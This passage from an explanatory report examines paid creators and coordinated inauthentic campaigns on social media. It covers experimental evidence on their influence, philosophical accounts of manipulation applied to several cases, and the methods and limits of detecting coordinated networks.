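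The researchers judge these effects larger than those of ordinary campaign outreach. The mostly apolitical creators were about as persuasive as the commentators, though they made roughly 23 political videos each, compared with 148. Participants also rated them as more trustworthy. This suggests that a campaign might do better to hire creators who rarely discuss politics than political commentators.

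Influencers who suddenly become political might lose followers. Chmel and colleagues cite research by Kim and York on Instagram influencers who did so after the Israel–Hamas war broke out. These influencers' most loyal followers began to disengage.

A programme called the Better Internet Initiative paid the apolitical creators to make about ten fact-checked, non-partisan videos each. The programme's managers helped design the study and are among its authors, but they had no access to the data.

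People who followed the non-political creators became more conservative, perhaps because they spent more time on social media when right-wing content was doing well there. Part of the difference between this group and the others therefore comes from its move to the right. The effects on party preference and voting were clearest in comparisons with this group.

The experiment is better evidence about creators with loyal followings than about volume campaigns. Participants spent months with the same five people, whereas someone who sees one of "Drew's" videos about grocery bills may never see him again. The quizzes also made a difference, since participants who only received recommendations remembered much less about the creators' videos. But people who choose to follow a creator may trust them more than paid viewers do, so the researchers think they may have underestimated creators' influence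 on real fans.

*Social media influencers can increase collective political beliefs and actions* (Merz and von Sikorski, 2025) reports studies with a total of 2,960 participants, in which influencers' messages increased people's intentions to take political action. However, people can easily state an intention in a survey without acting on it, and the American experiment found no increase in actual participation.

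### Can clients trust the agencies' results?

Agencies have a reason to exaggerate what they can do. The newsletter Garbage Day could find only one firm example of the music agency Chaotic Good's work. In that case, the founders claimed to have got fans of the television series *Yellowjackets* to make 40,000 videos with a song by the folk musician Kevin Atwater, whom the newsletter's writer had never heard of. An analyst also found three TikTok accounts that seemed to belong to the agency. The largest had about 64,000 followers, and some of its videos had only a few hundred views.

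This is a good reason to doubt the agency's boasts, but it doesn't show that the campaigns fail. Three accounts may not be typical of a large network, and agencies that run volume campaigns expect most of the videos to flop. Atwater may have gained many listeners without becoming famous enough for a newsletter writer to have heard of him.

Researchers at the newsletter Garbage Day have tracked music charts and social media for years, and they find that popularity usually spreads from streaming services to TikTok. A well-known artist releases an album, Spotify adds it to playlists, and the clips follow. An agency that posts hundreds of clips at the same time can then claim credit for interest that already existed. Some artists, such as the singer PinkPantheress, do become popular on TikTok first. In the newsletter's view, the influencer Andrew Tate succeeded in 2022 with roughly the method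 that Chaotic Good sells, but he had thousands of fans flooding TikTok with clips.

The music experiment suggests another reason to be cautious about agencies' success stories. If success depends heavily on chance, an agency with enough clients will have some hits even if its work has no effect. Suppose it promotes 40 songs, each of which has a 10% chance of success without any help. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%, and the agency will probably feature its successes in its sales pitch.

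A record company could test an agency by hiring it for a randomly chosen half of its new songs and comparing their sales with those of the other half. The test would need a lot of songs, because a single lucky hit could distort the comparison. The agency would have little reason to suggest this, and the marketing manager who hired it might not want to know the result.

### Close contests, journalists and trust

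Small effects can matter in a close election, but they are very hard to measure. Haley Stevens would have tied her Michigan Senate primary if about 0.5% of voters had switched from the winner to her.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of people an experiment needs in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people who would vote for the candidate anyway, and d is the change the researchers want to detect. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.005 (half a percentage point), the experiment needs about 160,000 people in each group. The whole creator experiment had 4,716 participants, and the study of Russian accounts had 1,496.

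Studies of this size therefore can't rule out that a campaign decided a close race, but this isn't evidence that any campaign has done so. When a few thousand votes separate two candidates, the weather, a bad debate or the other side's paid creators could also have made the difference.

Surveys that ask a random sample of users whether they have changed their minds can also miss effects on people who pass information to others or make laws. Some of the Indian and Turkish hashtags, for example, ended up in news reports and academic papers. A lobby group might need to convince only a few legislators that voters are angry.

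The belief that a campaign worked can have consequences too. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which gave them a reason to distrust the election. In Romania, nobody has shown how many votes the covert promotion of Georgescu changed, but it contributed to the annulment of a presidential election. Anyone who exaggerates a campaign's success, including its opponents, can therefore help the people behind it.

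### How people feel about secret payments

Many Americans object to campaigns paying influencers, even openly. Linzer and colleagues cite a July 2026 survey by the Rainey Center, a US policy organisation, in which 48% of respondents said campaigns shouldn't be allowed to pay creators to promote candidates, even with disclosure. 18% would allow it, and another 17% would allow it for some types of content. Three-quarters were concerned about creators who post about politics while receiving money from a campaign, political group or platform. A majority considered secretly paid influencers as worrying as AI-generated political content and foreign influence.

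These answers show what people think of the practice in general, but not how they react when they discover that a creator they like took money in secret. A person may object to paid influencers in a survey and still forgive a favourite one, just as many people complain about adverts and buy the products anyway.

The creator experiment gives some reason to expect a stronger reaction. Chmel and colleagues found signs that creators were most persuasive to participants who trusted them and felt connected to them. Discovering a hidden payment could damage that trust and make the creator less persuasive. But the researchers didn't test whether it would, and the hundreds of suspicious comments under Carlos Eduardo Espina's posts about Tom Steyer can't show this either, because followers who didn't mind had little reason to comment.

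## When does promotion become manipulation?

A campaign can be manipulative even if it changes nobody's mind, just as a swindler who fails to get a pensioner's savings has still tried to trick her. Evidence that a campaign had little effect therefore doesn't show that it was fair. Philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their definitions into three rough groups: influence that bypasses reasoning, trickery, and pressure such as nagging.

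### What the main accounts require

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. Influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion and coercion usually happen in the open, so people can take them into account. One weakness the paper lists is the bandwagon effect, which is similar to social proof. Campaigners and advertisers exploit this weakness when they buy likes.

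Many people would also call some open behaviour manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Susser and colleagues reply that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty have usually tried to hide it and failed.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares manipulation to adjusting three levers in another person's mind: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from what he considers its ideal setting. Lying also depends on the speaker's beliefs, since a liar says what he believes to be false. On this account, an advertiser who believes the impression an advert gives doesn't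 manipulate anyone.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. In one of his examples, officials warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change their behaviour. If the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the warning is true but likely to frighten people more than the figures justify. Sunstein counts this as mild manipulation, which might be acceptable if it saved lives. He also suggests that people who discover they have been manipulated often feel betrayed, with good reason.

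Barnhill (2016) questions Sunstein's condition, partly because some responses don't call for deliberation. For example, a listener who loves a song the first time she hears it hasn't reflected on it, but nobody has wronged her. If a hundred invented fans had helped win her over, her complaint would be that they were fake.

The accounts also differ on what makes manipulation wrong. Susser and colleagues think its deepest harm is to autonomy, people's ability to make their own choices. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so researchers need to test whether a technology reduces autonomy instead of assuming it does. This seems right, but the case against bought likes doesn't depend on such tests, because the likes give false information even to shoppers who are fully able to decide for themselves.

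### Why platforms use a different test

Meta's policy on inauthentic behaviour covers who is behind accounts and how they operate, regardless of what they post. A network of fake accounts posing as nurses could break it even if their advice about vaccines was accurate. A real doctor who posted a lie under his own name wouldn't break it, though he might break another rule.

This test is easier to apply than Noggle's account, which would require an outsider to know what the promoter believed, what the promoter thought the audience believed, and what effect the promoter intended. A platform can more easily check whether one person controls 300 accounts. Noggle concludes that manipulation is poorly suited to blame and punishment, because people can seldom be sure of a stranger's intentions. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) supports a moral right not to be manipulated but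 thinks a general legal right might be too vague and too broad, so he would start by banning the most egregious practices.

### Five cases

None of these philosophers discusses all five cases below, so the verdicts are inferences from their definitions. The last column applies a rule like Meta's.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Moving levers from their ideals (Noggle) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Rule on identity and behaviour |
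|---|---|---|---|---|
| A labelled advert | Usually not | Only if the advertiser means to mislead | Often, but mildly | Allowed |
| A secretly paid endorsement that the creator believes | Yes | Only if the creator thinks the fee is relevant | Probably | Usually allowed, though it may break a labelling rule |
| A bought batch of likes | Yes | Yes | Probably, though deception fits better | Forbidden |
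| Fans openly organising to make a song trend | Probably not | Not if they are sincere | Probably not | Usually allowed |
| Volunteers asked to post the same text | Only if the organiser hides the request | Only if the organiser wants the posts to seem independent | Depends on what readers can tell | Usually allowed, unless it counts as spam |

The accounts differ most over a creator who doesn't disclose her fee but sincerely thinks it is irrelevant. Noggle counts it as manipulation when a charity asks for donations without mentioning that most of the money goes on overheads, because it leaves out something donors need to know. Similarly, a creator who hides her fee because followers would trust her less is manipulating them. If she sincerely thinks the fee is irrelevant, she doesn't manipulate anyone on his account, although the agency that told her to keep quiet might. This seems too lenient,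 since her followers know equally little in both cases. The hidden-influence account handles the case better because it makes manipulation depend on what the followers could find out.

Bought likes are the clearest case, but they fit Sunstein's definition less well than the others. Sunstein says that truthfully telling people what most others do isn't manipulation, because they can use the information when they deliberate. Someone who sees a false count can deliberate just as carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. The problem is the false evidence, so "deception" is the better word. Sunstein's example in *Manipulation* is a seller who truthfully mentions dozens of satisfied customers although there is no evidence that the medicine works, whereas someone who buys likes doesn't have the satisfied customers either.

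Some bought engagement is visible only to the ranking system. Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulating a system from manipulating a person, and their definition of manipulation covers only the second. Tricking the ranking system can still affect people by changing what they can choose from. But a user who watches a video because it appeared in her feed, and judges it for herself, has a weaker complaint than one who trusted a false engagement count.

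Fans who organise in public aren't hiding anything. A stranger who sees their song on a trending list may assume the enthusiasm was spontaneous, but a quick search would turn up the fans' call for support. Hardly anyone investigates a trending song, though, so whether the influence counts as open depends on how strictly one reads "couldn't easily become aware".

The fifth case shows how a platform's rule can encourage organisers to be less honest. Fifty identical posts look rather like fifty signatures on a petition, and readers can see that somebody supplied the words. Organisers who ask volunteers to reword the text, as some did in India, are more likely to get past a spam filter, but they mislead readers more.

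### "All advertising does this"

Advertisers show attractive people in good lighting and leave out the product's faults. A promoter might ask why, if that is acceptable, a few hundred enthusiastic posts are not.

On Noggle's account, an advert isn't manipulative just because it appeals to emotion. Describing starving children vividly, so that listeners give their suffering the weight it deserves, is moral persuasion. But Noggle does count it as manipulation when an advertiser tries to suggest that a car will make its owner young, vigorous and sexy. The objection is therefore partly right, since some ordinary adverts are manipulative. That is a reason to think less of those adverts, and it doesn't excuse fake fans.

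Sunstein argues that the role of the speaker also matters. People understand that a car company wants to sell cars and a campaign wants votes, and they broadly accept some emotional pressure from both. He thinks the ethical objection grows stronger when the manipulator acts out of self-interest and succeeds in getting around people's judgement. A hidden promoter can do this more easily because the audience doesn't know to be on guard.

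*Congratulations, you discovered digital marketing*, Grace Robins-Somerville's defence of music marketing, illustrates the difference between promotion and manipulation, perhaps unintentionally. Robins-Somerville receives one or two hundred promotional emails a day and knows that someone paid for nearly all of them. She also interviewed a marketer, under the name Sophia, who has worked on unofficial fan accounts. "If the copywriting sounds like promo, you've failed at the job," Sophia told her. To promote a singer's new merchandise, Sophia would write something like "omg i neeeeeed that crewneck" rather than announce that it was on sale. Her posts depend on readers not knowing who paid for them, which isn't true of the emails.

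Critics can still exaggerate the power of advertising. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared its targets to a man whom demons fill with sudden passions for silk shirts, kitchenware and orange squash. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Phillips later used a large body of evidence to argue that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power. They probably overestimate the power of many paid posts too.

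### Activists and fans

Activists and fan groups use many of the same techniques as marketers. They agree on a time to post, boost one another's videos and try to work out which posts the ranking system promotes. Many have no advertising budget, so a rule against all coordination would hurt them much more than it would hurt a record company.

The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". This suggests judging whether coordination is acceptable by asking if a campaign would still work if the people it influences knew how it was organised. If readers who boost books by marginalised authors told everyone what they were doing, someone who then saw one of the books might still want to read it. Bought likes, however,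 would be useless if people knew they had been bought.

The test has to concern the people who are influenced, because announcing a plan on a fan forum doesn't inform a stranger who sees only the trending list. A fan campaign can also fail the test if its members open extra accounts to look more numerous than they are, which is what engagement sellers do for money.

Promotion that deceives almost no one can still be manipulative. The K-pop fans who filled #WhiteLivesMatter with music clips fooled hardly anyone, but they made it harder for people to find the posts they were looking for. Noggle counts flooding someone's attention with irrelevant material as manipulation because it keeps them from concentrating on what matters to their decision. People who approve of what the K-pop fans did but condemn a government for burying a protest hashtag need another reason to treat the two differently,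 such as the harm done by the racist posts or the government's greater power.

A good cause may justify manipulation. Many philosophers hold that manipulation always counts against an action but that other considerations can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. Few campaigns are that urgent, and nearly every campaigner believes in their cause. Even an activist with a good excuse should use an honest method if one would work as well.

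### Anonymous political speech

Some people can safely discuss politics only under a pseudonym. A civil servant who describes corruption under her own name might lose her job, and a dissident might go to prison. A rule requiring every political account to show its owner's legal name would silence some people who have important things to say.

However, protecting anonymous speech doesn't require protecting fake supporters. A dissident who writts under one false name hides her identity, but readers can still judge her arguments and see that they come from one account. If she runs 100 accounts that agree with one another, she also misleads readers about how many people share her view. In the 1780s, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the *Federalist Papers* under the single name "Publius". The name hid their identities, but it made three authors look like one, whereas astroturfers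 make a few people look like many.

A dissident may need a second account because the police are watching her first, and a platform can't always distinguish her from a propagandist without learning who she is. A government can also report her accounts as inauthentic to have them removed. Platforms therefore have good reason to enforce their rules carefully, but using 100 fake accounts to pose as separate people is still dishonest.

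### Can disclosure cure false popularity?

Paid posts can give viewers a false impression of how many people agree, even if each creator is sincere. A payment notice shows who is behind a post, but it does much less to correct that impression.

Suppose that 60% of people who try a good face cream praise it, and 40% of people who try a poor one do. A shopper who thinks a cream is equally likely to be good or poor reads ten independent reviews, all favourable. Each review multiplies the odds that the cream is good by 1.5 (60 divided by 40), so ten raise the odds to about 58 to 1. Now suppose the manufacturer had many creators try the cream and paid only the ten who liked it to review it. Every review is sincere, but the company could have found ten such people for a poor cream too, so the shopper learns almost nothing about the cream's quality from the reviews.

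If all ten posts carry a label, she can discount them. But she may not realise that the same company paid for all ten, especially if she sees them on different days and the labels don't name it. The posts may also help a hashtag to trend, and someone who sees only the trending list won't see any of the labels. Disclosure works best when it reaches everyone the payment influences, which is much easier with one endorsement than with a campaign of many posts.

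Even someone who knows about an influence may not be able to resist it. Sunstein regards openness as usually necessary, but not sufficient, to avoid manipulation. If a cinema announced that its previews contained subliminal adverts, for example, audiences could still object to them. In *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems*, Mondragón Briseño (2024) simulated a book recommender that gave some titles priority. The simulated readers' preferences changed by 9.79% when they didn't know about the priority and by 4.01% when they did, compared with 2.58% when no books had priority. These readers followed programmed rules, so the figures only illustrate how openness could weaken an influence without removing it.

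### How much of the blame belongs to platforms?

Promoters exploit systems that platforms designed, including visible like counts and feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement. In *Manipulation and the Affective Realm of Social Media*, Fischer (2022) argues that such systems favour controversial and emotional material, and that large numbers of likes put social pressure on users. Fischer defines manipulation as making an option feel more or less attractive, whether or not anyone hides the influence, and doesn't consider it wrong by default. On that view, an emotional feed may well manipulate people, but that doesn't settle whether it wrongs them.

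Platforms can also influence users without help from promoters. Sunstein recounts that Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he says people can be manipulated into spending hours on social media.

Whether a platform manipulates people when it spreads a promoter's fake popularity depends on how much intention matters. Susser and colleagues and Noggle both hold that manipulation must be intentional, so on their accounts a company that never meant to mislead anyone isn't a manipulator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Klenk requires less. He thinks someone manipulates people by influencing them while disregarding whether the method gives them reasons to do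 what the influencer wants. A company that ranks posts by predicted reactions, without caring why people react, seems to meet this condition.

The companies could reply that every feed has to put something first, so some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a man on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival out of the door to make the rival late for a job interview they both have. Similarly, a platform has to choose some order, but it is still responsible for the order it chooses.

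Platforms could also argue, with some justification, that buyers of fake engagement deceive them as well as their users. This defence is weakest for like counts, because the platform itself displays them as a record of what users did. If it has good reason to think that many of the likes are bought, it is passing on information it shouldn't trust, and it shares the blame when the count misleads users.

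The traders still share the blame, but competition can put honest traders at a disadvantage. If every other bakery in town buys likes, the one that refuses may disappear from local feeds. Its owner would still mislead customers by joining in, though she would have more of an excuse than the first bakery that did. She can't solve the problem alone, whereas the platform can change the rules for all the bakeries at once.

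## How are these campaigns detected?

Early detection software mostly checked individual accounts for signs of automation. This misses campaigns whose accounts each look ordinary. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) point out that one account changing its username isn't suspicious, but accounts that keep swapping the same usernames are probably coordinated. The researchers found 7,879 Twitter accounts that had shared usernames with others. Six of them shared seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and tried to raise money from both sides.

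Comparing accounts also works when people run them by hand. Pacheco and colleagues found likely bots and human-run accounts working together in the same campaigns, so searching only for automation would have missed some of the accounts.

### Building a coordination network

The standard method produces a coordination network, a map in which each point is an account and a line joins two accounts that have acted unusually alike, even if they don't follow each other or have any other visible connection.

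An investigator first chooses an action to compare, such as sharing a link, using a hashtag or a sound, or posting a near-identical video. The choice depends on what the campaign seems to be doing. For example, links are the natural choice if someone appears to be promoting a website. The investigator then sets a time window, such as one minute, and connects any two accounts that did the same thing within it.

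Each line gets a weight based on how much the two accounts' posts overlap. Suppose two accounts each share 20 links in a month, and 15 of the links are the same, posted within a minute of each other. Together they shared 25 different links (20 + 20 − 15), so their overlap is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6. This measure, the Jaccard coefficient, runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. If the 15 matching posts had been hours apart, a one-minute window would have counted none of them.

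Rare links should count for more as evidence of coordination, because thousands of people may share a popular news story independently. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) gives each item a weight of ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link shared by 5,000 gets a weight of 1.1, and a link shared by only ten gets 6.9.

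The investigator then deletes the weaker lines, perhaps keeping only the strongest 1%, and looks for clusters of accounts that are still connected. Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting the clusters by hand, because the network shows that accounts acted alike but not why.

The choice of time window strongly affects which accounts are detected. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, tested windows from ten seconds to a day on reposts from 14 known campaigns. When short windows found a group made up mostly of campaign accounts, the group usually included few other accounts. But short windows hardly ever found such a group in an Armenian campaign and one of two Venezuelan campaigns. Long windows caught slower campaigns but also included ordinary users who had reposted the same content.

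An organiser could spread the posts over an afternoon to evade detection methods that check only a short window. But a hashtag needs a sudden burst of posts to reach a trending list, so the organiser would lose some reach.

### Fan clubs, newsrooms and busy accounts

Some legitimate groups will also form tight clusters, including a fan club that agrees to post about a new song at nine o'clock and a newsroom whose reporters all share the paper's articles as they come out. Panayiotou and colleagues point out that people also coordinate to organise protests and pass on emergency information. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that its classifier sometimes mistook legitimate communities for state campaigns, including when those communities were reacting to real events.

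People with no connection to each other can post identical text. Many news sites, for example, have a share button that fills in the wording of a post. *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (2020) traced eight identical tweets to the *New York Times* button. The tweets appeared over more than 16 hours, with no two in the same minute, so a detector that only compares posts made within a short time window would have ignored them.

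Very active accounts can look coordinated when they aren't, because two people who post hundreds of times about the same subject will use many of the same hashtags by chance. To measure this chance overlap, Silva and colleagues simulated accounts that posted as often as the real ones but picked their items at random, in proportion to each item's popularity. Two simulated accounts typically had a similarity of about 0.2 if each had used ten hashtags, and above 0.9 if each had used 500 (counting repeats).

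In data on a Cuban government campaign, two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce a figure that high less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier one. A fixed cut-off would have treated the two pairs alike. Even after correcting for chance, a fan club can still be flagged, because its members really do choose the same hashtags more often than chance would predict.

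A tight cluster of accounts is a reason to investigate, but only weak evidence of a campaign. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) searched data on 26 known campaigns and found unusually dense clusters in almost every network, whether or not the clusters matched the campaign. Some clusters consisted mostly of ordinary accounts included for comparison.

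### Matching videos on TikTok

Copied text is easy to match, but copied videos are harder because they may have a new caption, a different crop or somebody's face in the corner. In *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025) collected 24,463 TikTok videos with German party hashtags from the two weeks before the 2024 European Parliament election. They built a separate network for each of seven kinds of similarity, including the exact sequence of hashtags, the description, the sound, the spoken words and the images. To compare images, they took one frame every three seconds and looked for near-matches.

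No single comparison was enough. TikTok gives each sound an identification number, but the sound gets a new number when someone downloads a video and uploads it again. About 70% of account pairs that matched on a full transcript didn't match on the sound number. The image comparison missed many altered copies and wrongly linked videos with long stretches of black screen.

The descriptions led to a group of accounts whose usernames typically combined a woman's first name with some digits. They posted clips from talk shows with slanted captions, and the same person appeared on several of the accounts. Most of the accounts stopped posting after the election. The method also found the Volt party's own campaign accounts, which were coordinating openly.

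Another large cluster formed around the dance song "L'amour Toujours", which supporters of the German far right had adopted. The accounts showed no clear signs of automation and were still active later, so the researchers suspect the song simply united people with similar views.

Repetition was more informative than timing. Similar videos often appeared over a long period, and two users could easily pick the same trending sound within a minute of each other by chance, but ten such matches are harder to explain that way. However, Wohlert and colleagues had no confirmed list of campaign accounts, so they can't tell what share of the real campaigns they found.

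### Habits and software

Some researchers have returned to judging accounts individually, but by their behavior instead of what they write. For *Beyond Content* (2026), Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu studied 12,064 Reddit users, 99 of whom Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. They recorded each user's sequence of actions, such as starting a discussion, commenting on one or replying to someone, and trained software to tell the linked accounts from the rest.

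The best model of users' actions distinguished Russian accounts from newcomers better than a model that read what they wrote. It scored 94.9%, compared with 91.2%, on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed accounts and false alarms and gives the two groups equal importance. When the models had only each user's first three actions, the gap was much wider, at 91.4% to 74.2%. The Russian accounts often began by starting several discussions in a row, whereas newcomers usually replied to existing ones.

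The data come from one operation between 2015 and 2018, and its workers may not have known that their habits made them detectable. An operator who uses AI to decide when to reply, like, or stay silent could probably imitate newcomers better. Three of the 99 accounts already behaved so normally that the models never detected them. Reddit may have identified these three from information outsiders don't have, such as internet addresses, or may have accused them wrongly.

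Schneider and colleagues also simulated accounts that had changed hands. When half of an account's history came from an ordinary user, the behavioural model did no better than the one that read the text. This seriously limits the behavioural model's usefulness for finding hijacked accounts like those in Turkey, many of which had long and genuine histories.

The software used to post can also reveal a campaign. Twitter used to record which app had sent each tweet. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) examined these records for 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. Some operators had given their apps names that looked official, such as "Twitter for I phone 0". In one cluster, 12 accounts used five apps only to retweet, mixing posts from respected newspapers with posts from fake local news sites. Activity on four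 of the apps rose and fell in the same hours, which suggests a single operator.

Pote and colleagues also tested a family of online games called RoundYearFun, whose players had complained that the apps posted and followed accounts without asking. When the researchers connected a new test account to one of the games, the account promptly followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four cryptocurrency posts, without receiving any notification. A detector that looked only for fake accounts would miss this kind of engagement, because the accounts belong to real players.

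Adding app records improved detection modestly. Across 26 campaigns, the median chance that a randomly chosen campaign account would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one rose from 0.56 to 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Popular apps can also create false connections. One cluster joined Turkish and Russian accounts that had nothing in common except that some of each used Hootsuite, a widely used tool for scheduling posts.

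### Crude campaigns are easier to find

In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) found one of the largest known networks with a simple rule. They searched posts that X had classified as Japanese for accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese. They then looked for wordings that more than three accounts had posted and that at least one account had posted more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if at least half of its posts used such wordings.

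This identified 734,173 accounts, which had published about 495 million posts between May 2024 and March 2026. The operators had tried to disguise the repetition with emoji, links and extra spaces. After the researchers removed these, the most common wording appeared 65.6 million times, though only 2,327 posts had matched it exactly before. Offers of easy money made up 23% of all the posts, and political claims made up 0.038%. Most of the reactions to the accounts' most popular posts came from accounts in the network.

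X evidently found these accounts suspicious as well, since it had suspended 96.8% of them by the time the researchers checked, compared with 22% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. But the typical account had posted for less than two days in total, so its operator may not have minded losing it.

The rule misses campaigns that reword each post, which AI can now do cheaply. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found that coordination around that war also relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting. Such findings could mean that most campaigns are still crude, or that researchers can detect only the crude ones.

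Iannucci and colleagues found a similar problem in the data that researchers use to test their methods. The campaign accounts in these data are ones that platforms have already caught. The team tried four ways of defining normal timing, and the two simplest worked best, which suggests that the known campaigns weren't trying to imitate ordinary users' schedules. Platforms may have caught them for that reason. A method that does well on these campaigns could do much worse on those that platforms have missed.

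Even known campaigns vary a lot in how easy they are to detect. On the measure Pote and colleagues used, the best version of Silva and colleagues' method scored 0.97 for the Cuban campaign and about 1.0 for a Venezuelan one. It scored 0.34 for one of the Iranian campaigns, which means it usually ranked ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the campaign's accounts.

Small groups are especially hard to find in a crowd. Iannucci and colleagues score each pair of accounts by −ln(p) − 1, where p is the chance that two unrelated accounts would act at least as close together in time. For a group of k accounts among n, one fast method works only if the group's average score is above roughly:

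√n ÷ (k − 1)

A group of 101 accounts among 10,000 needs an average score of 1 to be detected, which corresponds to timing that unrelated pairs would match about 14% of the time. A group of 11 needs an average score of 10, or timing that unrelated pairs would match about once in 60,000 times. Checking every possible group of 11 could in theory reveal weaker signals, but there are more than 10³⁶ of them. The formula assumes a single group and independent evidence from each pair, so real networks will differ, but it suggests that a dozen accounts that coordinate carefully may be harder to detect than a hundred that don't.

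### Most flagged accounts may be innocent

Suppose 1% of a platform's million accounts are inauthentic, and its detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will correctly flag 9,000 accounts and wrongly flag 19,800, so only about 31% of the flagged accounts will be inauthentic. This happens even though the detector is fairly accurate, because authentic accounts outnumber inauthentic ones 99 to 1.

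| Situation | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% inauthentic, 2% false alarms | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 1% inauthentic, 0.2% false alarms | 9,000 | 1,980 | 82% |
| 0.1% inauthentic, 2% false alarms | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |

In the first case, a platform that deleted every flagged account would remove about two honest users' accounts for each fake one. Having employees check each flagged account for five minutes instead would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of work for one person.

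A second test would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, 8,100 inauthentic accounts and only 396 honest ones would fail both tests, so 95% of the flagged accounts would be inauthentic. In practice, the two tests often make the same mistakes, because a fan club that shares hashtags probably shares videos too. Iannucci and colleagues found that combining several kinds of evidence helped less than their theory predicted, partly because most pairs of accounts matched on only one or two kinds.

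Published results can make a detector look more accurate than it would be on a real platform if campaign accounts make up a far larger share of the test data. In Silva and colleagues' data on a campaign from the United Arab Emirates, 86% of the accounts left after removing those with too little activity belonged to the campaign. A detector that flagged every account in those data would be right 86% of the time.

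False alarms also affect estimates of influence. Di Marco and colleagues measured low influence for coordinated accounts in the 2019 UK election, often about 10% of the potential reach in the larger chains of retweets. But a detector had picked out those accounts for their similar behaviour, and nobody had confirmed that they belonged to a campaign. For state-backed operations, the researchers used Twitter's own lists. In simulations, the accounts in most of the Iranian operations, and in those from Ecuador and Cuba, were at least as well placed to spread posts as the most central users. Those from Russia, China and Thailand were generally less well placed. The researchers acknowledge that faulty detection may explain some of the difference between the UK and the other cases.

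The retweet chains were partly guesswork. If Ben retweets Ann's post and Cara retweets it after seeing his retweet, Twitter's data show both Ben and Cara retweeting Ann. The researchers had to infer Ben's role from the fact that Cara follows him.

### Why paid creators are harder to find

Searching for fake accounts won't detect paid creators, because their accounts are real. A paid creator usually has a real name, a real phone and years of ordinary posts. Payment is by bank transfer or through a marketplace, so the platform may have no record of it.

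Looking for similar behaviour makes it much easier to connect accounts that exist only to promote one product, like those for the dating-safety app Tea, than creators who promote something occasionally. Suppose two creators each make 20 videos in a month, and two of each creator's videos promote the same candidate. If they have nothing else in common, their overlap is 2 ÷ 38, or about 0.05, far below the 0.6 for the accounts in the earlier example. The creators may also have used their own words and posted the videos on different days.

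Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that anyone had paid. If a campaign pays one woman to praise a candidate, and an unpaid supporter with a similar account copies her video word for word, software that analyzes only the posts can't tell which of them was paid. At best, it could identify posts that deserve a closer look, and it would probably flag many sincere supporters. If paid creators are rare, a public list of "suspected paid creators" could easily contain mostly innocent people.

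The agency's instructions can reveal a campaign, because creators who work from the same brief may use the same odd phrase or make the same factual mistake. But an agency can avoid this by asking for more variety, as Georgescu's moderators did with their volunteers, or by having AI write a different script for each creator.

### What researchers can obtain

Platforms can see internet addresses, devices and phone numbers that outsiders normally can't, and these would often show that one operator runs many accounts. Even so, the platforms in the NATO centre's 2025 tests missed about half of the fake accounts on average.

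Outside researchers also have less data than they once did. Pote and colleagues report that X has made data access extremely expensive and removed the record of which app sent each post, so nobody outside the company could repeat their study on current campaigns. The company also no longer provides Twitter's archive of the operations it had removed. Many detection papers published in 2026 therefore still rely on data from campaigns in 2021 or earlier.

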